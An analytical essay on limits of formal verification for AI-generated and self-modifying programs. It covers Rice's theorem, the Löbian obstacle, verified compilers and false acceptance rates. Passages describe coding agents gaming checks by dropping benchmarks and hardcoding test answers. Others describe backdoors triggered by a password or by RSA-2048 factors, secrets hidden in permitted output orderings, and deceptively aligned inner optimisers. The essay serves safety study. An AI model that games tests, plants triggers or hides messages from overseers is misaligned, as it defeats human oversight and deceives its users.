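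Pérez-Acle also proves which requirements avoid this problem. Suppose a requirement concerns only what an observer can see a program do. Certificates can then cover every program that meets it exactly when a finite record of events is always enough to show that a program meets it, and a machine can list all such records. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" qualifies, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Requirements that a program never do something, or that it always eventually do something, don't qualify.

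No sound certificate checker can certify every safe program, however many rules it has. For any such checker of n bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the checker can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the checker unsound. So no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden action. It also does nothing useful, so a program search loses nothing by excluding it.

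Pérez-Acle tested how often such gaps affect ordinary programs by running all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple machine language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe. Of 2.2 million longer programs he drew at random, about 1.6% were unsafe, and every violation appeared within 128 steps. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". However, a search doesn't sample programs at random. If it favours programs that pass a 128-step test, it may find unusual ones whose first violation comes at step 129.

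Most of the ideas are older, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. The argument about forbidden actions comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, and the account of which requirements certificates can cover parallels the classical Rice-Shapiro theorem. Still, Pérez-Acle usefully adds to Rice's theorem by showing that unlimited time for finding proofs isn't enough and by describing what a gatekeeper can guarantee. If some programs must be admitted and others must be refused, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that includes all of the first group and none of the second. Pérez-Acle counts the eBPF verifier and proof-carrying code as examples.

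### Time limits and finite computers

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem for them is decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. A checker can run the program until it either stops or repeats a state, which means it will loop forever. But with only 100 bits, this could take more than 10³⁰ steps.

Pérez-Acle proves that no method of analyzing the code avoids this much computation in every case. Suppose a checker always determines correctly whether a program will perform the forbidden action within T steps. He constructs a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answered early enough, the program would have time to do this within T steps, and the prediction would be wrong. So the checker must take at least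 a fixed fraction of T steps on this program, assuming that programs can simulate one another with little overhead.

A checker that is always faster than running the program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. A search can treat a missing answer as a rejection.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses a different theorem about finite systems. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a safety property is decidable for one fixed finite system but not across all possible finite systems. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a universal procedure, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe on computers of every size. For example, the program "if x ≤ y then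 y else x" correctly returns the maximum of x and y however many bits they have.

### Does a better proposer help?

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove that even a language model trained on every known proof can't overcome these limits. In their setup, a proposer suggests answers to a problem, and a verifier checks each one with a procedure that always finishes. A stopping rule limits the number of attempts. The proposer and the stopping rule can be any computer programs that always finish, including a large neural network.

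If an answer passes the check, the problem has an answer. But if no procedure can decide which problems have answers, the system will stop without finding an answer to infinitely many problems that have one. If there were only finitely many such problems, someone could add a table listing them, and the corrected system would decide every case.

In proof search, a better model will find more proofs within a given budget, but its failure to find one never establishes that no proof exists. The same is true of searching for inputs that make a program misbehave.

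Kang and Kim also show that no procedure can decide which programs are unsafe. They assume that at least one unsafe program exists, and that running another computation first neither causes nor prevents its violation. Their argument is the standard proof of Rice's theorem, applied to violations. They don't apply the theorem itself because it covers the output that programs return, and a program can break a safety rule while it is still running. They state that the paper rests on known results. The argument adds little mathematics, but it shows that the limit doesn't depend on how the search makes its guesses.

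According to the paper, a proof of safety in a logic T is true of the program it describes as long as T is consistent, even if T also proves false statements of other kinds. Suppose T proves that a program never breaks a rule, but the program does break it on some input after some number of steps. Working through that run step by step gives a proof in T that the program breaks the rule, so T is inconsistent.

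Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A safety proof in a logic T therefore always depends on an assumption that T can't prove, namely that T is consistent. Kang and Kim think accepting this assumption is worthwhile. Without proofs, the safety of each new program is a separate question, whereas all proofs in T share one assumption that logicians have studied for decades.

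### Programs that change themselves

So far, the program has stayed the same once the verifier accepts it. Some programs might produce their own replacements, and then people need to know whether a safety property will survive each change. Gumbau Mezquita describes such changes by a function Φ, which turns the text of one version into the text of the next. He proves that, for a behavioural property P, no procedure can decide for every program whether the old and new versions agree about P, meaning that both have it or both lack it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

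- Φ is computable and always produces a next version.
- If two programs return the same results, their next versions do too.
- A program that never returns anything lacks P, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has P, but its next version doesn't.

The second assumption makes agreement about P a behavioural property of the old version. The other two assumptions about P ensure that some programs have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem "applied one level up".

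The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support his conclusion that no procedure can determine whether a program *known to have* P will still have it after the next change. In his example, P means returning a result for every input, and each new version returns a result either for input 0 only or for no input. The new version never has P, so a procedure that always predicts that P will be lost is always right.

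The last assumption also excludes the most relevant case. Suppose a system installs a new version only after a sound verifier has accepted a proof that the version has P. Then no program with P turns into one without it, and the theorem doesn't apply. So his broader conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification is too strong.

He also claims that every practical verifier can miss persistent violations. His proof assumes that a verdict depends only on how the program behaves on finitely many inputs. This is true of tests but not of proof checkers, which work from the program's text. The two-case proof for the running example, for instance, is finite but covers every pair of numbers. Of the three 2026 papers, his adds the least to Rice's theorem.

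### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a component that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a *utility function*, which measures success, for example as the total reward expected over the machine's lifetime.

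The machine runs its ordinary method while the proof searcher tries pairs consisting of a proposed change and a proof. It can extend a proof only by fixed instructions such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't insert a false step. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

making this change now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is

When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The change can affect any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

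Schmidhuber argues that the machine won't accept the first small improvement and miss a better one, because it must prove that changing its program now is better than leaving it as it is. Leaving it as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps making a better change later. He therefore calls the change globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher.

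Schmidhuber's Gödel machine passes over any improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves that any change is useful. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people would do little better when no proof exists. That conclusion seems hasty, since engineers often adopt changes because they do well in tests, without proof that they will keep doing so.

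The new program may also contain a proof searcher, which will make further changes that nobody can list in advance. To show that the new program is better, the old one may have to show that these later changes will be good.

### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing their paper, explains why they were interested in proofs. If each change has a small, independent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk grows with the number of changes. At 0.1% per change, for example, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 changes is 63%. A mathematical proof adds no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true.

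Suppose that an agent takes an action only after proving in a logic T that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The obvious argument for doing so is:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So the successor will take only safe actions.

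The agent can establish the first line by examining the successor's code. The second line seems harmless, since the agent relies on T for its own actions. But the agent also has to prove the second line in T, and this is where *Löb's theorem* applies. For any statement φ, and any logic T with enough arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T also proves "if φ is false, T doesn't prove φ". If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged logic proves that T doesn't prove φ. Since adding "φ is false" leads to a contradiction only if T proves φ, the enlarged logic has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

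If T could prove the second line of the argument for every action, it could prove that if T proves erasing the disk is safe, then erasing the disk is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that erasing the disk is safe, and likewise for every other action, however dangerous. A useful logic therefore can't prove that its conclusions about safety are always right. It can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe.

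This difficulty is known as the *Löbian obstacle*. It would matter little if the agent could foresee its successor's actions and check each one in advance. But the reason for building a more capable successor is often that it will find actions the agent wouldn't have thought of. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discuss how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

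### Partial solutions and their costs

One solution is to give the successor a weaker logic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that T₀ is consistent. By Kang and Kim's argument, if a consistent logic proves that something bad never happens, then it never happens. If safety has this form, an agent that uses T₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₀. T₂ can likewise include the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Each successor's logic is weaker than its predecessor's, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of at most 100 successors in this way.

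Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report other technical methods of avoiding the obstacle for agents that reason by strict logic, though they acknowledge that these only partially address the underlying puzzles. They also extended their approach to environments that the agent only partly knows, but they called their extension to probabilities "very crude".

A simpler solution is to let the agent approve a successor if it can prove that the successor acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. The agent can prove this from the code, without claiming that T's conclusions are true. People who already accept T can then conclude that all the successors' actions will be safe. The agent can't draw this conclusion, and no successor can act on facts that can't be proved in T. This still suits program search, because people choose the verifier and its logic before the search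 begins.

Finally, the agent could reason probabilistically. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, but he didn't show that their properties would persist. The paper sketches persistence results for agents that maximise expected utility. In this literature, properties that persist are said to *tile*. *Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as tiling if agents that have them will avoid changing them when they modify themselves.

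Probabilistic conclusions are less stable than logical proofs, because new evidence can make a likely conclusion unlikely but cannot invalidate a proof. They also bring back the risk of error at each change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes, sometimes wrongly. Its probabilities of accepting harmful changes must add up to a finite total, while its probabilities of accepting beneficial ones must add up to infinity. A constant error rate of 0.1% fails the first condition. Error rates that halve with each change meet it, but the gate might then become so strict that improvement stops. The paper proves that both conditions can be met in some settings but not in others.

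The practical importance of the Löbian obstacle is uncertain. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one model is unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that the paper doesn't describe how a realistic AI would work, but that a simple model lets researchers state exactly what they can't yet do. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that systems built differently will face the same obstacle.

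### A compiler that improves itself

Some programs can produce improved versions of themselves without meeting the obstacle at all. Chlipala, in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, proposes building a compiler that compiles itself repeatedly, with proof that every version is correct. Its correctness theorem for a compiler C would be:

for every source program s, the compiled program C(s) behaves in the same way as s

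A compiler is a program too, so s can be the source code of a compiler. If that source code is correct, the theorem guarantees that the compiled version is also a correct compiler. The new compiler can then compile the next version, and by induction every later version is correct.

This avoids Löb's theorem because the proof doesn't assume that whatever T proves is true. It establishes a theorem about what programs do, and each generation applies that theorem to one more program. The compilers don't search for proofs to decide what is safe. If somebody adds an optimisation to the compiler, the new source code needs a new proof, but the same outside checker can check it in the same logic. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply either, because no step turns a correct compiler into an incorrect one.

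In exchange, the specification, the logic and the checker have to stay fixed. The compiler can become faster or use less memory, but it can't adopt a new standard of correctness. Compilers suit this arrangement unusually well because their main requirement is so clear. A comparable theorem would be much harder to write for a general AI system that sets its own objectives in new situations.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Chlipala names CakeML as a verified compiler that can compile itself. CompCert can't, because it compiles C but is written mostly in Rocq's own language. Self-compilation alone doesn't produce endless improvement, because if the source code stays the same and the compiler always makes the same choices, the second round produces the same program as the first. Chlipala therefore wants the compiler to search large numbers of alternative programs in parallel. A faster version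 could examine more of them in the same time and produce a better successor.

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to a particular program. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same trick to every new version of itself, so the backdoor survives in compiled programs even if the attacker removes the trick from the source code. This violates the correctness theorem because the compiled program doesn't behave like its source. A proof about the compiler that actually runs would therefore rule out the attack.

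The theorem doesn't determine which of many correct programs the compiler produces, and Chlipala warns that this freedom can be dangerous. If a compiler runs as a service for many users whose source code is secret, it could choose among equally correct outputs for one user in a way that reveals another user's code. Its response time could reveal secrets too. He suggests defining a set of safe, fully determined behaviours and letting the system pick one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", but somebody still has to make sure that every behaviour in the set is safe.

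## Does passing the verifier make unwanted behaviour unlikely?

A program that has passed a verifier is usually less likely to show unwanted behaviour than one that hasn't. How much less likely depends on how often the verifier accepts programs with unwanted behaviour, how many candidates the search tries, and how it chooses among those that pass. Unwanted behaviour here includes behaviour that the specification doesn't forbid.

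### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 1% of a search's candidates are bad, and that the verifier accepts 0.1% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others. For each candidate:

chance of being bad and passing = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

chance of being good and passing = 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198

The share of bad programs among those that pass is therefore 0.00001 / 0.19801, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. The verifier cuts this share by a factor of about 200 because it accepts good programs 200 times as often as bad ones.

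A search that returns the first accepted program needs about five candidates on average and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of returning a bad one. Now suppose that the search continues until it has tried 100,000 candidates. If they are independent, the chance that at least one bad program passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

By then the search has accepted about 19,800 programs. If it picks one at random, the risk is still only about 1 in 20,000. But if the search selects for some feature of the bad program, the risk is 63%, and with a million candidates that risk rises to more than 99.99%.

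Searches of this size are realistic. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes experiments with up to 10,000 language model samples per problem, and a search that enumerates short expressions can try millions of them.

### Hard tasks produce more false acceptances

In that calculation, 99% of candidates were good. If the verifier stays the same but the task is so hard that only 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, the chance that a candidate is good and passes falls to 0.0002, while the chance that it is bad and passes rises to almost 0.001. About five out of six accepted programs are then bad.

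*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models in mathematics, gives the general formula:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − α) · ε / ρ

Here α is the chance that an answer is correct, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the share of all answers that pass. An accepted answer is less trustworthy when fewer answers pass. To measure this, the researchers grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then asked human experts to recheck a sample of the accepted answers. A larger share of the accepted answers were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the issue.

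The same effect limits how much a search gains from extra attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes an experiment that penalised wrong programs that passed their unit tests. More attempts soon brought diminishing returns and then losses, even though later attempts at a given task are no worse than earlier ones. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the later attempts go to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

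*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms on three programming benchmarks that a model's accuracy and its rate of false acceptances are linked. A weak model therefore can't fully compensate by making more attempts.

These coding experiments used unit tests, which miss far more errors than a proof checker does, so their figures don't apply to formal verification. The arithmetic still holds for any verifier that sometimes accepts a bad program. It fits Vamshi and Yang's results with a buggy version of Lean, where quadrupling the number of samples added one genuine proof and four false ones.

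### What if the errors are not independent?

The 63% figure depends on treating every candidate as an independent draw, but a verifier's mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of containing a bug that 1 in 10,000 candidates would exploit, and that no bad program can pass without the bug. The average risk per candidate is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one bad program passes in 100,000 attempts falls from 63% to 10%. If the bug exists, though, about ten bad programs will pass.

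Running the same verifier again would not catch them, because the same bug would let them through. A second verifier that also accepts 0.1% of bad programs but makes independent mistakes would reduce the original 63% to about 0.1%. Real verifiers fall between these extremes. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two Lean kernels by exploiting a different bug in each. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* accounts for correlations between repeated calls to a verifier and between different models that propose answers.

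Candidates also stop being independent when the search builds on programs that passed, as an evolutionary search does by copying and varying them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to make discoveries, describes a "contamination trap" in which wrongly accepted results stay in the collection that guides the next round, so the search produces more like them. Keeping the system close to a fixed starting point limits how far it drifts, but leaves the invalid results in the collection.

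### What a sound verifier changes

A sound verifier never passes a program that violates the specification, no matter how many candidates the search tries or how cleverly it searches. This is the main advantage of a proof over a very accurate test. With such a test, a more powerful search is more dangerous because it is more likely to find a violating program that passes.

However, a sound verifier can still accept programs whose unwanted behaviour the specification permits. In the first calculation, 1% of candidates were bad. Suppose that 0.9% violate the specification and 0.1% meet it but do something unwanted. A sound verifier rejects all of the first group. If it accepts 20% of the second group, the same rate as for good programs, then about 1 in 1,000 accepted programs is bad.

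That is 20 times the 1 in 20,000 from the first calculation, where the verifier was unsound but caught 99.9% of all bad programs. So a sound verifier with a gap in its specification can protect less than an unsound one that checks for the right things. Checking more candidates doesn't help, because among 100,000 candidates, at least one permitted but unwanted program is practically certain to pass.

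### How much does the specification leave open?

Suppose an online shop wants a program that sorts products by customer rating. The specification requires the output to contain the same products as the input, with higher ratings first. If ten products all have five stars, the program may put them in any order. There are

10! = 3,628,800

possible orders, all equally correct. Choosing one of them takes log₂(3,628,800), or about 22, bits of information.

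This remaining freedom is enough to do harm. The program could always put one seller's product at the top, where most customers will see it. If the program also had access to a secret, it could encode the secret in the order. An accomplice who knew the code would learn nearly 22 bits from each list, so six lists could reveal a 128-bit encryption key. With 100 equal ratings, a single list could carry about 525 bits.

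The freedom also applies separately to every input. A program may keep the five-star products in alphabetical order on every list that anyone tests, then favour one seller when a particular product appears. If the specification allows k₁ outputs for the first input, k₂ for the second, and so on, the number of permitted ways to behave is

k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × …

so even a small choice for each input adds up to an enormous number of possible programs.

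Most of this freedom is harmless. Customers rarely care which of two five-star kettles comes first, and a specification that settled every such detail would take much longer to write. The likelihood of unwanted behaviour depends on how many of the permitted options are harmful and how the search picks one.

### Random, score-driven and hostile choice

Consider again a sound verifier with a gap in its specification, so that 1 accepted program in 1,000 is bad. The table compares a search that picks an accepted program at random with one that returns a bad program whenever it has found one:

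| Accepted programs found | Risk if the choice is random | Risk if the search prefers bad programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.99% |

With *random* choice, the risk doesn't depend on the size of the search. In the shop example, a program picked this way is unlikely to favour a particular seller consistently, and its lists have a negligible chance of spelling out an encryption key.

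*Score-driven* choice can match either column or fall anywhere between them. If the score is unrelated to what makes a program bad, the risk is the same as for random choice. If bad programs tend to score higher, the search will favour them even if nobody intends it to. For example, if the shop scores accepted sorting programs by profit, the search will favour programs that put the highest-margin products first, even if the shop's owner wanted a neutral list. If the score penalises the unwanted behaviour, the risk can be lower than with random choice.

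A *hostile* search is worse than the table suggests, because it can deliberately write a bad program and propose it first. The risk then depends on whether the verifier accepts any harmful program that the search can find, not on the share of bad programs among ordinary candidates. A low rate of problems in a language model's past samples is therefore weak evidence of what a model trying to cause harm could get past the same verifier.

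### Leaving only one possible behaviour

One remedy is to specify the program so completely that the search has no choices left. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, John Regehr (2026) recommends this as an ideal for code written by language models. He argues that developers cannot rely on a model to do part of a job well if it has the option of doing that part badly. He therefore advises them to give the model automatic checks for as many aspects of the program as possible, including correctness, speed and size.

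Regehr's main example of failure is a C compiler written by Claude. It passed a demanding test suite but still had 34 serious errors that were easy to find. Regehr thinks it would have avoided them if the tests had included Csmith and YARPGen, tools that generate endless new test programs. The compiler also contained elaborate optimisation steps that barely improved its output. Nothing in the development process measured the quality of that output, and Regehr guesses that simply counting the instructions executed would have led to a much better result.

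His success story concerns *transfer functions*, the rules a program analysis uses to work out which values are possible after each operation. The eBPF verifier uses such rules to track which bits of a number are 0, 1 or unknown. A transfer function should be sound, meaning it never rules out a value that can occur, and precise, meaning it rules out as many other values as possible. Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. A function that reports every bit as unknown is sound but useless, and one that reports an arbitrary 0 or 1 for every bit is precise but often wrong.

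When Regehr gave the coding agent Codex tools to check both, it wrote better transfer functions than he had seen in real compilers or obtained from his group's random search. The functions were rather long, because he hadn't limited their size.

For behaviour that a formal specification describes, people can check directly whether any choice remains:

for every input i and all outputs o and o′, if the specification allows both o and o′ for i, then o = o′

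The three-clause specification from the running example passes this check, but the version without the third clause fails it. The shop's specification fails for any list with two equal ratings. It would pass if it also required products with equal ratings to stay in their original order, which would leave no room for favouritism or hidden messages in the list.

Removing freedom can exclude useful programs. The rule about original order excludes heapsort, a standard sorting method that needs very little extra memory but can rearrange equal items. A simple alternative is to let the search return any correct sorter and then have a small trusted program restore the original order of equal items. Other tasks need several possible answers. For example, a program that generates encryption keys would be useless if its specification allowed only one key. Its designers can still remove the program's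 own choice by supplying random bits from a trusted source and specifying exactly how to turn them into a key.

A specification that permits only one behaviour can also be wrong. If someone specifies f(x, y) = x + y by mistake, every accepted program will compute the wrong function. And two programs with identical outputs can still differ in running time, memory use and how easy they are to maintain.

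Regehr calls zero freedom "aspirational" and lists qualities he doesn't know how to check automatically, including good architecture, a polished interface, and the absence of needless complexity. One agent, for example, added an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel tasks to a program that only runs one task at a time. He also lists security, because automatic testing may not detect that a program misuses a cryptographic library. He concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable where such qualities matter. He has also seen models cheat on the checks they do receive, by leaving out inconvenient benchmarks and writing the expected answers to specific tests into a program.

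### Returning the first accepted program in a fixed order

A second remedy leaves the specification as it is but prevents the search from influencing which accepted program is returned. Before the search begins, people fix an order for all possible programs, for example by length and then alphabetically. The search must return the first program in this order that the verifier accepts, but it may use any method to find it.

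The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed this idea in a 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He later withdrew the post's larger proposal, but the observation about fixed orders doesn't depend on it. If people receive the shortest correct answer, with ties broken alphabetically, a hostile source has no influence over which correct answer they get. This removes the danger one commenter described as an answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

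Christiano also pointed out the main weakness, which is that a fixed order doesn't help if a typical correct answer is harmful. His example was that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. The same can happen with small programs. Without the third clause in the running example, a search in order of size returns x + y, even though nobody chose it maliciously.

The shortest accepted program is also not typical. Short programs tend to leave out anything the specification doesn't require, such as erasing a password from memory after use. If the specification omits something that takes extra code, picking the shortest accepted program may therefore be riskier than picking one at random.

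The rule is also hard to enforce. To know that a program is the first to pass, somebody has to rule out every earlier one. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so checking them all is feasible only for very short programs. If people instead trust a hostile source's claim that no earlier program passes, the source can skip passing programs until it reaches one it wants. A source that can skip up to 999 passing programs without anyone noticing has as much choice as one that picks freely from 1,000.

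### Does any specification prevent a takeover?

These remedies try to reduce the remaining freedom. Chlipala is more optimistic about specifications that leave a lot of freedom. He claims that almost any proven specification rules out one of the worst outcomes, an attacker taking full control of a running program.

Attackers often take control by *injecting code*, which means getting a program to treat their input as instructions. In a buffer overflow, for example, the input is longer than the memory set aside for it and overwrites whatever comes next, which may include the program's own code. Programmers have found defences against many such attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. Some recent methods run pieces of the program's existing code in an unintended order, without injecting any. A specification that had to list every such technique would never be complete.

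In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, Chlipala argues that no list is necessary:

1. Suppose that the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. Call it BAD.
2. Suppose that a verified program has a flaw that lets an attacker run any code.
3. The attacker could then upload code that does BAD.
4. The program would violate its specification on that input.
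5. But the proof covers every input, including the attacker's. So the program has no such flaw.

His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. One specification might give the exact sum to return for each request, while another might require only that everything the service returns be a positive number. Either is enough for the argument, because an attacker with full control could make the service return zero, which would violate both.

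In an earlier article, *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018), Chlipala made the same point about a program that finds the shortest path through a network. One might prove that the program's answer is always a shortest path, that it is always a path, or only that every point in it belongs to the network. A buffer overflow that gave an attacker control would make all three statements false.

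The argument is valid, and it is useful because it covers techniques nobody has invented yet. It also applies to program search, because the proof covers every input whether a flaw is an accident or a deliberate backdoor. A backdoor that gives full control therefore can't pass a sound verifier. But the conclusion is narrower than it may appear.

Suppose that when a request to the adding service starts with a secret password, the program runs the rest of the request as code for up to one second. If the code produces a positive number in that time, the program returns it; otherwise it returns 1. Requests without the password get the correct sum. This program returns only positive numbers, so it meets the weaker specification, but an attacker who knows the password can make it run code of their choice. If that code can read other customers' requests, it can send them out encoded as large positive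 numbers.

Chlipala's conclusion that no injection attack can install "arbitrary code" therefore holds only if "arbitrary" includes returning zero. The proof rules out unlimited control, but an attacker may still gain any control the specification allows. The stricter specification excludes this program because its answers to requests with the password aren't the correct sums. A program could still run the attacker's code and then return the correct sum, but it could no longer send data out through its answers.

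The same is true of Chlipala's example of a shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. As he observes, this would violate even the rule that no order may exceed the credit card's limit, because the repeated order could be huge. But an attacker who controlled the agent could obey that rule and still buy worthless goods from their own shop until the money ran out. Requiring the user to approve each order would give much better protection.

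The argument also covers only what the proof's description of the system includes. The proof has to extend to the machine code and everything it relies on, because a flaw in an unverified part can give an attacker control of the whole program. The memory error in Lean's runtime was such a flaw, since it affected even programs with complete proofs. If the description covers only the numbers a service returns, a program that also sends data to a stranger can still satisfy it. Chlipala acknowledged this problem in 2018, soon after researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which use timing differences to read secrets from processors. He suggested including the time of every visible action in the formal description.

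For similar reasons, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* treats verification as one layer of defence among several. A proof stops attacks that rely on a difference between a program and its specification, but attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world, or side channels such as timing.

Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who tamper with stored data, sensors or the training data of a learned component. Either the part they tamper with doesn't matter to the specification, or tampering with it could cause a violation, which the proof rules out. He says this reassurance covers learned components only when they are minor parts of a system that people can verify without knowing what those components learned. Much of current AI instead puts a learned model at the centre. He also expects people to give a superintelligent system such wide latitude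 that no concise specification could describe what it should do.

### Can a proof replace trust in the author?

In 2010, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a proof could justify trusting an AI system that came from a hostile source. Christiano argued that any good theory of what makes an AI system safe should provide a way to check proofs of safety for some class of programs, whoever wrote them. Yudkowsky replied that the proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while they built a system and while it modified itself. He said that verifying a finished system from a hostile superintelligence would require considerably stronger techniques.

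For narrow properties, the evidence since the 1990s supports Christiano's view. In Necula and Lee's work, a kernel could safely run a packet filter from an attacker because the filter's proof established every property the kernel required. Yudkowsky's doubts concern a much broader property, which nobody has adequately specified.

A programmer who wants to help will usually write a sensible program even if the specification has gaps, because they also know what the user is trying to achieve. A hostile source will look for the most harmful program the specification allows. The same specification, with an equally valid proof, can therefore be good enough for code from a trusted colleague and far too weak for code from an adversary.

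## Can a verifier screen out programs with aims of their own?

A search that isn't designed to cause harm might still return a program that works against its users, if the program has an aim of its own. An *inner optimiser* is a program found by a search that itself searches for ways to reach some aim, which may differ from that of the people running the original search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible plans or actions and selects among them by some criterion. By this definition, a chess program that compares moves is an optimiser, but a table of stored moves isn't, even if both always play the same moves.

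An older name for inner optimisers is *optimisation daemons*. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives natural selection as the classic example. Natural selection favoured DNA that made more copies of itself, and in one case this produced a brain that could pursue goals. Those goals used to correlate with having many descendants, but no longer reliably do.

Paul Christiano described a more troubling case in *Open question* (2018). Suppose people search for an algorithm that made good predictions in the past, then use it to predict the future. The search might return an agent that predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. When circumstances change, it may make "predictions" that serve its own aim instead. Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether this was a real problem, but he wanted a strong argument that it wasn't.

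### When a proof makes the aims irrelevant

Suppose a search for a program that returns the larger of x and y finds an inner optimiser that answers correctly only because it expects people to delete it otherwise. If a sound verifier confirms that this program meets the full three-clause specification, the program returns the larger number for every input, even when a wrong answer would serve its aim. Its aim can affect only what the specification leaves open, such as how long the program takes to answer.

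A proof also covers inputs that no tester could find. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger discusses a program that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the factors, so no test can include them, but somebody may publish them after the program is in use. In the running example, with N for RSA-2048, such a program might be:

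if 1 < x < N and x divides N, then 0 else the larger of x and y

This program passes every test anyone can currently write. But N has factors, so the claim that the program is correct on all inputs is false, and a sound verifier will never accept it.

This protection is missing when people can judge a program only on past data. Whether a program will predict tomorrow's rainfall correctly depends on the weather as well as the program's text, so it can't be proved from the text alone. A verifier can confirm that the program gives the right answers for the last 1,000 days, but an inner optimiser waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own aims would pass too.

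On AXRP, Hubinger describes a system trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. Its users then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A system that learned to reach the end and one that learned to reach the arrow behave identically in training but differently in the new mazes. The arrow-seeking system might even go to the end during training *because* it wants to reach arrows later and expects training to change it if it reveals this. Hubinger and his co-authors call this *deceptive alignment*.

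Past behaviour does provide some evidence. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a program that behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed but unknown probability. If all values of this probability are equally likely at first, and the program has behaved acceptably for m steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next n is:

n / (m + n + 1)

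After a million steps of training, this is about 0.1% for 1,000 steps of use, but 50% for another million. The calculation also assumes that conditions in use are the same as in training. A program that can read the date could behave well on every day in the training data and badly afterwards, in which case the formula would not apply.

### Conditions that would keep inner optimisers out

Arbital lists four conditions, and recommends that at least one of them hold wherever a system applies strong optimisation:

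- The search is known to be too weak to produce an inner optimiser.
- The space of possible solutions is so restricted that it can't contain one, however hard the search tries.
- The AI that runs the search understands the problem well enough to avoid creating anything else that reasons towards goals.
- The AI creates only subordinate agents that share all its goals and safety properties, such as letting the same switch turn them off.

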